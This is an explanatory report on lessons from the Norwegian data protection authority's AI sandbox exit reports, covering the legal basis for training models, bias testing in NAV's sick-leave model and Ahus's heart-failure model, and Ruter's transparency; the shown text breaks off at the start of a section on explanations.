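# Lessons across the exit reports of the Norwegian data protection authority's AI sandbox

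## The Norwegian AI sandbox and what its exit reports are

Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, supervises how companies and public bodies handle information about people, and can fine them or order them to stop. Since 2021 it has also run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which it advises selected projects closely for three to six months. Each participant brings a plan, such as one for an AI system that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and discusses it with the authority's lawyers and technologists. At the end, a public exit report sets out what they concluded about the law. Datatilsynet had conducted 16 such projects by the end of 2024.

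### The law behind the reports

Most of the advice concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that also applies in Norway. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. This includes names, as well as sick-leave histories and logs of the exercises a pupil has solved, if they can be traced back to the individual. Training a model on such data counts as processing it, as does storing it.

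Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, which must be one of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is the best known. Public bodies more often rely on a legal obligation or a task in the public interest, both of which also require a supplementary legal basis, meaning a national law that supports the processing. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) describes a dispute over which ground applied to a tool for analysing pupils' work. Norwegian schools have a duty to provide good education, but Datatilsynet doubted that this duty strictly required a data-heavy AI system, and held that the project should rest on the public-interest ground rather than on a legal obligation.

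Health data, ethnic origin, religion and a few other kinds of more sensitive information form the special categories, and anyone who processes them needs a further legal ground under Article 9 of the GDPR.

The GDPR also determines who is responsible for compliance. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor acts on the controller's behalf. A hospital that trains a model on its patient records is a controller, while a company that stores the records on the hospital's instructions is a processor. Buying a finished product does not transfer the controller's responsibility to the seller.

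Two broad principles, fairness and transparency, apply in addition to these rules. Fairness forbids uses of data that people could not reasonably expect or that treat them badly without justification. Transparency requires that people can find out, in language they understand, what happens to their data. Neither principle specifies what a developer should build. Paul and Åm quote a Datatilsynet official who, at a 2022 workshop, described the sandbox as a chance to dig into "issues where we don't know the answer", with fairness and transparency among the examples.

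### How the sandbox began and whom it admits

The Norwegian government announced the sandbox in its national AI strategy of January 2020. Regulatory sandboxes began in finance, where supervisors let firms try new products on a limited number of customers. Datatilsynet had lobbied for one in data protection, prompted partly by a visit to England and exchanges with the British data protection authority. It later took much of its method from that authority. The scheme opened in autumn 2020 as a two-year trial. Its funding rose from NOK 3 million that year to NOK 9.2 million in 2022, according to the consultancy Agenda Kaupang's evaluation, *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023). From 2023 the government made the sandbox permanent and widened its subject from AI to privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation.

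To enter during the AI years, a project had to involve AI, benefit individuals or society, stand to gain from the guidance, and fall under Datatilsynet's supervision. An internal committee interviewed every applicant, an outside reference group helped judge the benefit to society, and the authority's leadership made the final choice. Datatilsynet favoured questions where the law was uncertain and the answer would help others. The first round drew 25 applications for four places, the second 21 for four, the third 11 for three, and the fourth 6 for two. Datatilsynet attributed the fall to less marketing and a narrower call for applications.

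The table lists the AI projects by the year in which Datatilsynet selected them. Four projects won places in the second round, but Stenstadvold and colleagues describe only three.

| Selected | Participant | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Age Labs | Can anonymisation open biobank data for the early detection of age-related disease? |
| 2021 | Secure Practice | May a service profile employees by cybersecurity risk in order to tailor their training? |
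| 2021 | NAV, the welfare agency | May it predict which people on sick leave will need follow-up? |
| 2021 | AVT, a schools project | Can schools analyse pupils' activity data and still protect their privacy? |
| 2021 | Finterai | Can banks train a model against money laundering without sharing customer data? |
| 2021 | Simplifai and NVE, the energy directorate | May public bodies let machine learning record and archive e-mail? |
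| 2021 | Helse Bergen, a hospital trust | May it predict which patients risk rapid readmission? |
| 2022 | Ahus, a university hospital | Could a model that predicts heart failure discriminate? |
| 2022 | Ruter, Oslo's public transport company | How can it be open about AI in its travel app? |
| 2022 | Doorkeeper | Can video analysis that masks faces make camera surveillance less intrusive? |
| 2023 | Norwegian Police University College | May a tool patrol the open internet for signs of child grooming? |
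| 2023 | Mobai | How can face recognition verify identity with less risk to biometric data? |
| 2023 | NTNU, a university | What must a public body do before it uses Microsoft 365 Copilot? |
| 2023 | Juridisk ABC | Which legal bases can support a generative AI tool for legal advice? |
| 2023 | Norwegian Directorate of Health | How can generative AI adapt health information to different groups? |

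### How to read an exit report

Datatilsynet cannot exempt participants from the law, and it does not certify or approve what they build. The sandbox framework does state, however, that the authority does not intend to take corrective measures against a project while it takes part. Paul and Åm found a notice in every exit report that the recommendations are guidance and not an enforcement decision. The participant remains responsible for obeying the law, may disregard the advice, and could later face an inspection by Datatilsynet.

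Each report has a limited scope because the participant and Datatilsynet choose a few questions at their first meeting, and the workshops keep to those. If a report leaves out information security, for instance, that does not mean Datatilsynet examined the security and found it adequate. Most projects entered the sandbox at an early stage, so the assessments tend to concern an intended design rather than a system in daily use. NAV's report, for example, has separate parts on the tension between privacy and fairness and on how to explain the use of AI, which an agency can consider long before it has a finished product.

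The guidance still matters to participants, several of whom told Stenstadvold and colleagues that an assessment from Datatilsynet counts for more than one from a law firm. One thought the lack of case law added to this. But the conclusions can be hard to pin down. In the project on child grooming, Datatilsynet saw no sufficient legal basis for processing live chat data or for training on past criminal cases. Yet its officials presented the question of training on real cases as ten to twelve pages of nuanced assessment, with an answer closer to "do it this way" than to yes or no. Paul and Åm suspect that such advice can sometimes hide a conflict the authority preferred to avoid. It therefore seems wise to look in each report for where Datatilsynet finds a legal basis missing or doubtful, and to give that finding more weight than the constructive tone around it.

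### How Datatilsynet passes the lessons on

The sandbox gives a handful of firms free advice at public expense, on the grounds that everyone else can learn from it. Datatilsynet describes this as free guidance in exchange for full openness about the assessments. Its web page *Reports from the sandbox projects* collects short summaries and the full reports, though the English version lacks Age Labs and Juridisk ABC. DataGuidance's *Norway* dates the Juridisk ABC report to 11 December 2024. Datatilsynet's page also links to a themed report on transparency, which draws on three of the projects.

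The sandbox also has seminars, a newsletter and a podcast called *SandKasten*. Datatilsynet made an online course on legal basis with the business network Digital Norway because so many applicants had asked about it. It also uses lessons from the projects in its responses to public consultations on new legislation.

Datatilsynet asked Agenda Kaupang to assess, among other things, how widely the sandbox's lessons spread. Stenstadvold and colleagues read project documents and held 25 interviews or conversations: 2 with staff and managers at Datatilsynet, 6 with participants, 13 with outside experts and organisations, and 4 with representatives of the ministries that funded the sandbox. Participants were very satisfied, and the evaluators thought it unlikely that they could have gained as much elsewhere. The sandbox's reach beyond participants was weaker. The newsletter had grown from 115 recipients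 to 591, and podcast episodes drew roughly 650 to 1,000 listeners, but several experts believed that the sandbox mainly reached "menigheten" (the congregation), meaning people who already follow data protection. Universities and large technology companies were largely outside this group.

The evaluators also had specialists read the exit reports. The technical specialist found solid advice for developers in some reports and mostly description in others. The legal specialist noted that the reports seldom refer to existing practice or to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which makes it hard to see whether Datatilsynet is applying settled law or going beyond it. Stenstadvold and colleagues recommended more technical expertise, faster approval of the reports, more analyses across projects and a register of recurring themes.

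The evaluation is useful for understanding the reports, but its evidence about their effect is rather limited. Datatilsynet commissioned it, it included only six participants, and the evaluators themselves say the effect on outsiders is hard to measure. They did not examine cost-effectiveness.

### The 2025 reorganisation and the finance reports

Datatilsynet reorganised the sandbox in 2025, citing the evaluation. According to its annual report, *Årsrapport for 2025*, the authority now admits projects continuously instead of in rounds, varies the form of the work, and has changed how extensive the reports are so that it can publish findings faster and more simply. It also puts more of the examples and answers from the sandbox into the general guidance on its website. One full-time coordinator runs the scheme and borrows specialists from the rest of the organisation. Two projects finished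 in 2025, and eight were under way at the end of the year.

Five of the eight belonged to a joint sandbox with Finanstilsynet, the financial supervisor, on how banks and insurers may share data to fight economic crime. In Finanstilsynet's *Fem prosjekter tas inn i den regulatoriske sandkassen for å utforske datadeling*, Datatilsynet's director, Line Coll, called the sandbox a flexible and informal meeting place for clarifying regulatory questions. Four reports followed on 18 February 2026, covering payment fraud, money laundering, a channel for tips about insurance fraud, and wider use of data from BankID, the Norwegian electronic identity service. In the money laundering project, the banking group Eika and the consultancy KPMG concluded that current rules allow only limited data sharing between banks.

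The four finance reports should be cited differently from the earlier series because the participants wrote them. A conclusion in them may be the view of a company with an interest in the answer. Datatilsynet had the main responsibility for the text of the earlier reports, so a legal assessment there is the authority's own guidance. The finance reports also concern data sharing more than AI, so they add little to the findings on training, bias and explanation.

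### Adviser and enforcer at once

Paul and Åm's study, published in December 2025, examines a more basic problem, which is that Datatilsynet may later have to punish a project it has helped. They analysed project plans, exit reports, annual reports and seminar transcripts, and completed interviews with three Datatilsynet officials in autumn 2024. They argue that in the sandbox the authority turns from a watchdog into a partner in finding solutions, and sometimes starts to treat data protection law as an obstacle to innovation. In the schools project, Datatilsynet advised the participants to use a pending amendment of the Education Act to obtain the legal basis they lacked.

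The officials thought the two roles combined well. They said the sandbox "is not a compliance check" and that what they learn there about real data flows should help them ask better questions in inspections, though they had no examples of this yet. They also said nothing "horrific" had come up in the projects so far. Paul and Åm report no case in which the authority treated a former participant leniently. They infer the risk that the authority will lose critical distance from the set-up, and three interviews with its own staff could hardly confirm that risk or rule it out.

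Their second criticism is that the sandbox tilts towards the public sector. Of the 16 projects, nine were explicitly about public services or administration and four more touched on them. Officials called this unintended. Paul and Åm attribute it to the strength of the Norwegian public sector, whose large bodies have the staff and the mature projects that Datatilsynet prefers. Selection also seems to have played a part, because private applicants outnumbered public ones in each of the first four rounds, by 41 to 22 in total. Some of the private firms were proposing tools for public use, so the applicant and project counts are not exactly comparable. Because of the tilt, the reports are much more useful on statutory tasks than on, for example, a company's commercial interests as a ground for training.

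The officials themselves raised the lack of follow-up. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project," one of them said, and another thought later enforcement action fairly unlikely given the resources for inspections. They were surprised that nothing seemed to have come of their advice that NAV's sick-leave model needed a clearer legal mandate. The strain on resources has hardly eased since, as complaints from individuals rose from 902 in 2024 to 1,848 in 2025 while the number of staff fell slightly. An exit report therefore records advice at one moment, and readers have to find out elsewhere whether the participant took it.

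### The separate sandbox under the EU AI Act

Norway is preparing a second AI sandbox, which is easy to confuse with this one. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up an AI regulatory sandbox, and Norway intends to follow the Act. In June 2025, the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance decided in its *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* to place the new sandbox in KI Norge, a national centre for AI within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency. The agency will run it with Datatilsynet and Nkom, the communications authority. Datatilsynet is to take part whenever a project involves personal data, and it will keep its own sandbox.

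The new scheme will offer things the old one cannot. *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, Schultz's presentation from the Digitalisation Agency, lists a form of relief from fines, use of the results in certification, and permission to use personal data to develop and test certain systems of public benefit.

Norway has no statute for any of this yet. The government had planned for its AI law to take effect in late summer 2026. By August, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), the minister was aiming to present a bill in spring 2027, and the Act's incorporation into the EEA Agreement, through which EU law reaches Norway, was still unsettled. The government has already proposed NOK 45.1 million for KI Norge in 2027, but Ruud (2026), in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, criticises the lack of a clear account of what the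 money should improve. Until the law is in place, AI projects in Norway remain subject to existing legislation, including the GDPR, which the exit reports interpret.

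## Legal basis for training: the welfare agency's sick-leave model

The welfare agency NAV has to follow up people on sick leave at fixed points. The person and the employer must meet within seven weeks. At eight weeks, NAV checks whether the person is doing some form of activity or qualifies for an exemption. Before the absence passes 26 weeks, NAV must consider a further meeting, dialogue meeting 2, between the person, the employer and the doctor or other professional who certified the sick leave. NAV must decide by week 17 whether to call that meeting, so an adviser has to estimate more than two months ahead whether the person will be back at work.

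NAV suspected it was holding too many of these meetings and built a machine learning model to improve the estimate. The model predicts how long the absence will last, and the adviser weighs the prediction with the other information in the case. NAV hoped to spend less time on each assessment, spare people unnecessary meetings and focus on those who needed one. According to Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), the tool was practically ready for use when NAV entered the sandbox, and the agency had already done thorough legal work. The project therefore seemed likely to be more a quality check than joint development.

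### From the GDPR to the National Insurance Act

NAV relied on GDPR Article 6(1)(e), which permits processing necessary for exercising official authority, and did not plan to ask for consent. For the health data, it also relied on Article 9(2)(b), which concerns rights and obligations in social security law. Both grounds require a supplementary legal basis.

The purpose of the processing must follow from national law or be necessary for the exercise of official authority. Datatilsynet did not require the law to mention machine learning or describe the exact processing, but the law must be clear enough for people to foresee how the authorities will use their data, and it must set limits that prevent arbitrary use. Datatilsynet drew the requirements for clarity and limits from section 102 of the Norwegian Constitution and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, both of which protect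 private life. It added that the more intrusive the processing is, the clearer the law should be, so the same provision can be clear enough for one use of the data and too vague for another.

NAV mainly cited section 8-7 a of the National Insurance Act, which requires it to hold dialogue meeting 2 unless the meeting seems "obviously unnecessary". NAV read this together with section 21-4 of the same act, which gives it a general power to collect information for its tasks, and section 17 of the Public Administration Act, which requires an authority to inform itself as well as possible before deciding a case. Section 4 a of the NAV Act also gave it a general power to process personal data.

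### Why training was more doubtful than use

Datatilsynet considered the use phase and the development phase separately. In the use phase, the model processes data about a person whose meeting NAV has to decide on anyway. NAV argued that the law need not authorise the particular method as long as it is proportionate. The legal basis then depended on whether a prediction would intrude more on the person than an ordinary assessment, and whether the statutory task made it necessary to use so much data in this way. NAV considered the processing both proportionate and necessary. Datatilsynet accepted that NAV could have a legal basis on these grounds, though it mostly recounted NAV's assessment and did little to test it.

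In the development phase, the model learns from the data of a large number of former claimants, none of whom will benefit from the prediction or attend the meeting. The data include diagnoses, sick-leave histories and the free text in sick notes. NAV may process data to judge whether a meeting is obviously unnecessary in a particular case, but Datatilsynet thought that, on a natural reading, this power does not cover building a tool for such cases in general. Training would involve far more data than ordinary casework, from people who were no longer on sick leave, and much of it would belong to the special categories of personal data. Such intrusive processing required a clear law, and Datatilsynet doubted that NAV's provisions were specific enough.

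Datatilsynet did not directly address the argument that training does a former claimant little harm because no decision about that person follows from it. Its reasoning suggests the reply that a person who gives NAV a diagnosis to receive sickness benefit cannot tell from the National Insurance Act that NAV may later use it to develop software. Datatilsynet acknowledged that a more efficient NAV could benefit society, but did not treat this benefit as a substitute for legal authority.

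Datatilsynet regarded a legal basis for development as a precondition for using the model in decisions about meetings, so the doubt about training also affects the finished model. NAV's stronger legal case for everyday use could not make up for that doubt.

The report's summary is firmer than its body. In the summary, Datatilsynet wrote that NAV *has* a legal basis for using AI as decision support, and called only the basis for development uncertain. The English web summary, Datatilsynet's *NAV*, has the same firm wording. According to the body, NAV *can* have a basis for use, but only if it has one for development, which is doubtful. Paul and Åm err slightly in the other direction by reporting a conclusion that NAV had no sufficient basis for processing data on the insured population. The conclusion in the body is the safest one to cite.

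NAV also wanted to fully automate the calling of meetings eventually. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions without real human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Datatilsynet thought that a decision to call someone to a meeting might meet this threshold, because the person would have to attend and could, as a last resort, lose sickness benefit for staying away. A decision not to hold a meeting might fall below the threshold if the person had a real chance to request one, but Datatilsynet pointed out that not everyone on sick leave has the resources to do so. It left NAV to judge whether separating the two kinds of decision was practical. Even with an adviser involved, the process could become automatic in practice if busy staff accepted every prediction.

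### Schools, archives, police and hospitals

The schools project, AVT, had much the same difficulty as NAV. Its partners, which were the local authorities' association KS, a learning technology centre at the University of Bergen, and Oslo's Education Agency, wanted to analyse pupils' activity data to assess the pupils and adapt the teaching. Because the project relied on the public-interest ground, the partners needed a supplementary legal basis. Two workshops dealt with the question, and Datatilsynet found the existing basis insufficient, according to Paul and Åm.

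Simplifai's archiving tool sorts e-mail for public bodies and suggests what they should record. A legal obligation could serve as the basis here, since public bodies have to keep records. Datatilsynet concluded in *Simplifai and NVE* that public bodies may use the tool as decision support. It was less sure about continual learning, in which the model keeps training on e-mails after a public body starts using it. The basis for archiving might not cover this unless the data were anonymous. A product already in daily use can therefore still raise the problems of the development phase. A public body that buys such a tool would need to know whether the model keeps learning and whose e-mails it learns from.

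In PrevBOT, the Norwegian Police University College's project against child grooming, training seemed easier to justify than use. The college wanted to train a model on chat logs from criminal cases in which the courts had found that grooming took place. Datatilsynet reported in *The Norwegian Police University College* that the project had outlined how the college could lawfully conduct this research. But it warned that approval for the research might have little value if the police could not lawfully use the result. A working PrevBOT would analyse the conversations of victims and perpetrators, and also of people who happened to be online. Datatilsynet left the lawfulness of such use for a later assessment, possibly in a new sandbox project.

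This is considerably more favourable than the finding, reported by Paul and Åm, that the Police Databases Act did not give a sufficient basis for training on past cases. The two accounts may be compatible, because research can rest on different rules from the development of an operational police tool. If so, the college could study a prototype while the police still lacked authority to turn it into a product. Either way, it would be a mistake to cite PrevBOT as a general permission to train on criminal records or as a general ban.

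The hospital trust Helse Bergen seems to have had the fewest legal problems. Its readmission model was fully developed when the project began. Paul and Åm describe the case as technically and legally mature, so Datatilsynet could concentrate on how to run such a system responsibly. They do not name the legal basis for the training, so the case cannot serve as a precedent for any particular provision.

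Health law probably gave the hospital a clearer route, however. The government's bill *Endringer i helsepersonelloven og pasientjournalloven*, put forward in the 2020–2021 parliamentary session, would amend the laws on health personnel and patient records. Its full title mentions the use of artificial intelligence in the health service, and it has a separate section on developing and using decision-support tools. The contrast probably arose because lawmakers had considered the development of such tools in health care, whereas the sick-leave provisions were about meetings. The sensitivity of the data cannot explain it, because NAV's data were also about health.

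### Training by private developers

A private company can rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), which public authorities such as NAV cannot use when they perform their statutory tasks. This ground requires no supplementary law, but the developer must weigh its own interest against the interests of the people in the data. Juridisk ABC wanted to use court decisions to train LawAi, an assistant that answers managers' questions about the Working Environment Act. DataGuidance reports that the sandbox project examined which legal bases could support this. The training may rest on legitimate interests, provided that the company removes identifying details quickly and effectively.

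The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, also addressed the legal basis for training in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The Board accepted that companies can rely on legitimate interests both to develop and to use AI models, and set out three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, which it is not if the company could reach its goal with less personal data. Finally, the rights and interests of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. This depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect, for example whether they had published the data themselves. It also depends on what the company has done to protect them, such as replacing names with codes or letting people opt out before training starts.

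The Board also examined what happens when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the authorities must judge case by case whether the unlawful training makes later use unlawful. A company that deploys someone else's model should investigate how the developer trained it. If the model is anonymous, so that nobody is likely to extract personal data from it, the unlawful training should not by itself make later use unlawful. Datatilsynet's condition in the NAV case, that lawful use requires lawful development, seems stricter. But the comparison is limited because the Opinion is about legitimate interests and leaves aside the rules on special categories of personal data, which were central to NAV's model.

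The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write some of this into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus proposal would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. It would also allow some sensitive data to remain in a training set after the developer has tried to keep them out. The European Parliament and the Council would have to approve the changes, and Norway would then have to incorporate them through the EEA Agreement. The changes could make the legal position of a company like Juridisk ABC more secure, but they would do little to solve NAV's problem, since NAV cannot invoke legitimate interests for its casework and uses diagnoses on purpose.

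### New legislation as the remedy

Datatilsynet concluded that NAV would need a clear and explicit supplementary legal basis, adopted through legislation, before developing the model further. It saw this as a general problem, since the laws under which public bodies process personal data seldom allow for machine learning. It also recommended new archive legislation in the Simplifai project. Its main argument for legislation was that the process includes public consultation and formal studies, and so gives citizens and politicians a say in how the state develops AI with people's data.

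Paul and Åm's concern that the authority treats data protection law as an obstacle rests partly on this advice. An official who had worked on the NAV project told them that whenever the team met a legal barrier to innovation, it would take up the issue, for example by pushing the ministry for changes in the law.

The objection applies more strongly to this way of speaking than to the recommendation itself. A clear law is required so that elected politicians decide how far the state may go, and Datatilsynet respected that requirement by sending the question to them. Stretching the National Insurance Act to cover the training instead would have been worse for claimants. But Datatilsynet also assumed what the politicians' answer should be when it called on them to facilitate the development of AI in the public sector. They might equally decide to keep former claimants' diagnoses out of training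 altogether. The protection a new statute gives will depend on its limits, and the NAV report contains little about these beyond the words "responsible framework".

NAV drew the same lesson in a presentation published by the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, listing its sandbox experience as evidence that new areas needed legislation. In slides for the University of Oslo, NAV asked whether the rules belonged in general administrative law or in the law on each service. It also pointed out that there is no sharp line in practice between analysis and product development, though the law may treat them very differently. A statute would therefore have to define when ordinary statistical work becomes training.

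Almost four years after the exit report, Paul and Åm found no follow-up for NAV. The Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion (Arbeids- og inkluderingsdepartementet) has proposed changes to the NAV Act that would clarify the municipalities' basis for processing data and regulate joint responsibility between them and the state. These proposals concern who may handle data in ordinary services, not the use of old cases for training.

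The question of legal basis was still open for schools in 2023, more than a year after AVT's exit report. That year, an expert group on learning analytics recommended clarifying the legal basis in basic, higher and higher vocational education, according to a summary by Eurydice, the European information network on education. The group also noted in its report, published by the Norwegian government, that people trust schools significantly less than other public agencies to protect children's privacy. A general power to analyse pupils' data might satisfy the GDPR's formal requirement but do little to reduce that distrust.

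The government has gone further for the police and border control. On 13 March 2026 it proposed a bill, *Endringer i politiregisterloven og grenseloven mv*, on using personal data to test and develop their information systems. The government wrote that several public bodies had gained such powers in recent years, for cases in which fictitious or anonymised data would make the purpose impossible or disproportionately difficult to achieve, but its summary does not name the bodies. The bill defines testing and development broadly enough to include training models that the police build themselves. It could therefore fill much of the gap that Paul and Åm describe in the PrevBOT case, although authority to train a model would not settle whether the police may let it read live conversations.

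The police bill is also a useful test of the democratic argument. In the consultation paper that preceded it, the government proposed real safeguards. The police could use personal data only when anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, they could not use some kinds of information, and the controller would have to approve the use. In certain cases, the police would also have to consult Datatilsynet first. But the government planned to put these limits in regulations, which a ministry can change without a vote in parliament. The statute would mainly confirm that the Police Databases Act applies to testing and development, and let the government regulate the details.

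The consultation also drew few comments from outside the state. Of the fourteen bodies that commented on the proposals, seven belonged to the police, including the security service and the Police University College, and another was Datatilsynet. The only non-governmental organisation to comment was the Norwegian Bar Association. The government had also invited Amnesty International, Save the Children and the Norwegian Centre against Racism, but none of them submitted comments.

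## Bias testing and explanation: a heart-failure model and a travel app

A model with a sound legal basis can still work better for some people than for others. Datatilsynet examined this most directly with Akershus University Hospital (Ahus), which was developing a model to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors would use the prediction to support their decisions. The Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet), a public body that gives guidance on discrimination law, joined the project. The exit report came out in February 2023.

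### The heart-failure model

Ranjbar, Skolt and colleagues summarised the results in *Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*. They worked at the hospital, Datatilsynet and the Ombud, so the summary is the participants' own account.

Participants in the heart-failure project found it hard to turn the legal idea of fairness into something a developer could measure. The GDPR does not define fairness, and the word's meaning changes with what society considers fair. Machine-learning researchers have measurable definitions, such as statistical parity, under which a model gives a positive result equally often in each group. But statistical parity would suit a heart-failure model badly, because the disease is much more common among older people. The Norwegian Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act was more helpful because it lists twelve protected grounds, including gender, ethnicity and age, from which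 a developer can work out which groups to compare.

Ranjbar and colleagues identified four sources of bias: existing bias in health care, the collection of data, the design and deployment of the model, and its misuse. If doctors have overlooked heart failure more often in one group, for example, a model trained on their diagnoses may learn to overlook it too. Aequitas' *Introduction and background*, from a project on fairness in AI, notes that ECG abnormalities vary between ethnic groups, and that an algorithm's ability to detect them depends on having enough data from each group. This is general background, not a finding about the Ahus model.

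The transport company Ruter faced the data-collection problem in a model for planning ticket inspections, which it developed outside the sandbox. Past inspections show fare-dodging only where inspectors went, so a model could keep sending them to the same places. Ruter acknowledged in *Kunstig intelligens (AI) inn i bærekraftarbeidet* (2023) that such models can be biased. It designed its pilot assuming that the historical data were flawed, partly to collect better data.

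Ranjbar and colleagues judged the risk of bias in the ECG model to be low but gave no error rates for different groups. They still thought Ahus might need to control the data, monitor the model and retrain it when necessary, and train clinicians to use it. But information on the protected grounds is generally unavailable, and collecting it may conflict with other rules. A hospital knows its patients' age and sex, so the missing information is presumably about attributes such as ethnicity. Without it, monitoring could show that the model had become less accurate overall but not that it performed poorly for one ethnic group.

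They also suggested that a fairness assessment may consider the whole course of treatment, so a biased algorithm might be acceptable if all patients receive the same treatment in the end. This is reasonable where doctors examine everyone properly whatever the model predicts, but less reassuring if a low score means that a patient never gets a further examination. The hospital would again need data on each group to find out whether this happens.

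The year after the exit report, Ahus adopted an AI policy (Ahus, 2024) that requires an assessment of fundamental rights when the hospital introduces or changes an AI system, and protection against discrimination throughout the system's life. Ahus researchers also continued to study what ECG predictions of heart failure reflect. *Associations Between Echocardiographic Traits and AI–ECG Predictions of Heart Failure* (Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models can detect disease that a standard measure of the heart's pumping misses, but that the features of the heart behind the predictions remain unclear.

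### How NAV compares outcomes

NAV had a more concrete test for its sick-leave model. It compares the model's results across groups, which it calls outcome fairness, rather than against a fixed standard. If the model wrongly predicts a long absence, NAV may hold a needless meeting, but if it wrongly predicts a short one, a person may miss a meeting that could have helped. NAV considered the missed meeting worse because the statutory exception covers only obviously unnecessary meetings, which suggests that it is better to hold a meeting when in doubt.

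To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that 200 people in each of two groups need a meeting, and that the model misses 20 in group A and 40 in group B. The miss rate is 10% in A and 20% in B, so people in B are twice as likely to go without a meeting they need. The overall miss rate of 15% (60 out of 400) doesn't show this difference.

Group size also matters. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If each group had 20 people and the model missed 2 in one and 4 in the other, the miss rates would still be 10% and 20%, but the difference could easily be chance. Discrimination against people with a particular combination of characteristics, which Datatilsynet thought might be especially severe, is hard to test for because these groups are often small.

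NAV could narrow the gap by calling people in group B to meetings at a shorter predicted absence. But this would cause more needless meetings in that group, and treating people differently because of their group may itself be discriminatory.

Comparing prediction errors can also miss some unfairness. NAV can see afterwards how long an absence lasted, but not whether a meeting would have helped. Datatilsynet gave the example of pregnant women, who may have long absences in which a meeting is obviously unnecessary. The same may apply to people with a partial disability pension who are on sick leave for a year before applying for a full one. In these cases, correctly predicting a long absence could lead NAV to call an unnecessary meeting. Datatilsynet also pointed out that the GDPR protects individuals, so a model can be unfair to someone with a rare combination of characteristics even if the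 group averages look fine.

NAV planned to compare groups by characteristics including gender, age and diagnosis. Datatilsynet suggested also including people with addictions, caring responsibilities or low incomes. After discussions with the Ombud, Datatilsynet thought that a model affecting only meetings would not necessarily reach the legal threshold for discrimination, but that a model affecting benefits would probably be different. It also doubted that the law allowed anyone to set an acceptable percentage of discrimination.

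Advisers discriminate too, and their decisions are hard to compare across thousands of cases. A model has the advantage of making the differences measurable, but it can also repeat the same unfairness in every NAV office.

### Why a bias test may need new personal data

In the example above, NAV could not calculate either miss rate without knowing which group each of the 400 people belonged to. It would need to know this even if the model did not use group membership, because the model may still treat the groups differently based on other information, such as a diagnosis, that can be closely related to group membership.

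Datatilsynet distinguished between data that the model already uses and data that NAV would add only for the test. NAV already uses a person's diagnosis in following up sick leave. To test for ethnic bias, it would have to obtain and process data irrelevant to whether to hold a meeting. It would have to assess afresh whether this was lawful, including whether it had a ground under Article 9. People on sick leave could also reasonably expect NAV not to use irrelevant information about them.

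Some methods reduce the conflict, but none seems to resolve it completely. Datatilsynet mentioned anonymised or synthetic data without examining them in depth. Synthetic data can reveal a real difference between groups only if the real data used to build them contain it. A hospital or agency could instead ask volunteers to state their ethnicity for a study, but the volunteers might differ from everyone else.

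Datatilsynet also referred to the draft of Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, which deals with this conflict. The version adopted in 2024 lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data, not share them, and delete them once the bias is corrected.

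In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this permission to a new Article 4a and extending it to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so anyone who wants to rely on the permission should check the amended wording.

Nobody in Norway can rely on Article 10(5) yet, because the AI Act is not part of Norwegian law. Even once it is, the original wording would probably help Ahus more than NAV, because software that helps to diagnose heart failure is likely to count as high-risk, while a model that only informs decisions about meetings may not. Another question is how the permission fits with the GDPR. Håvard Sveier Ottemo's article in the law journal Lov&Data (2025) analyses Article 10(5) in terms of the supplementary legal basis for processing special categories of personal data, the requirement that caused NAV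 difficulty in training its model.

### What Ruter should tell its passengers

Ruter wanted to use AI to suggest journeys suited to each user of its travel app. It hoped more people would then use public transport, cycle or walk. Because Ruter depends on public trust, it used the sandbox to discuss how to be open about its use of personal data. The discussions also covered whether Ruter is the controller for data that stay on a user's phone.

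The basic duties are the same as for any other use of personal data. An organisation must tell people who it is, why it is processing their data and what kinds of data it uses. This information must be easy to find. People can also ask to see the data the organisation holds about them. When an organisation collects data directly from someone, the GDPR requires it to give this information at that time. If it later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell the person first.

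Ruter asked how precisely it had to define in advance its purpose for using personal data, since AI's strength is finding connections that nobody expected. The GDPR requires the purpose to be specific and explicit. A company could probably meet this requirement by saying that it uses past searches to suggest journeys, even if it doesn't know which patterns the model will find. But a passenger would learn very little from "improving our services", and using the same searches to plan ticket inspections would be a new purpose.

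In March 2023, four days after Ruter's exit report, Datatilsynet published the themed report *How to succeed with transparency*. Datatilsynet describes it as an experience-based report on how to communicate about AI, and it covers ethics, technology and design as well as legal duties. A long privacy notice may contain everything the law requires, yet passengers may still not know why they see a particular suggestion. Datatilsynet made a similar point in the NAV case, saying that a meaningful explanation depends on language, design and who will read it.

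Ruter's current privacy policy for the app has some of these qualities. It tells users that they can search for journeys and buy tickets while remaining effectively anonymous to the company, and that their home and work addresses stay in the app if they have not registered. This gives people a practical choice, though the policy does not show whether Ruter wrote it that way because of the sandbox.

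### Explanations for advisers and people on sick leave

NAV has to explain its model to two main groups. Advisers need to know how much weight to give a prediction, and people on sick leave need to know how NAV uses their data and how they can object.

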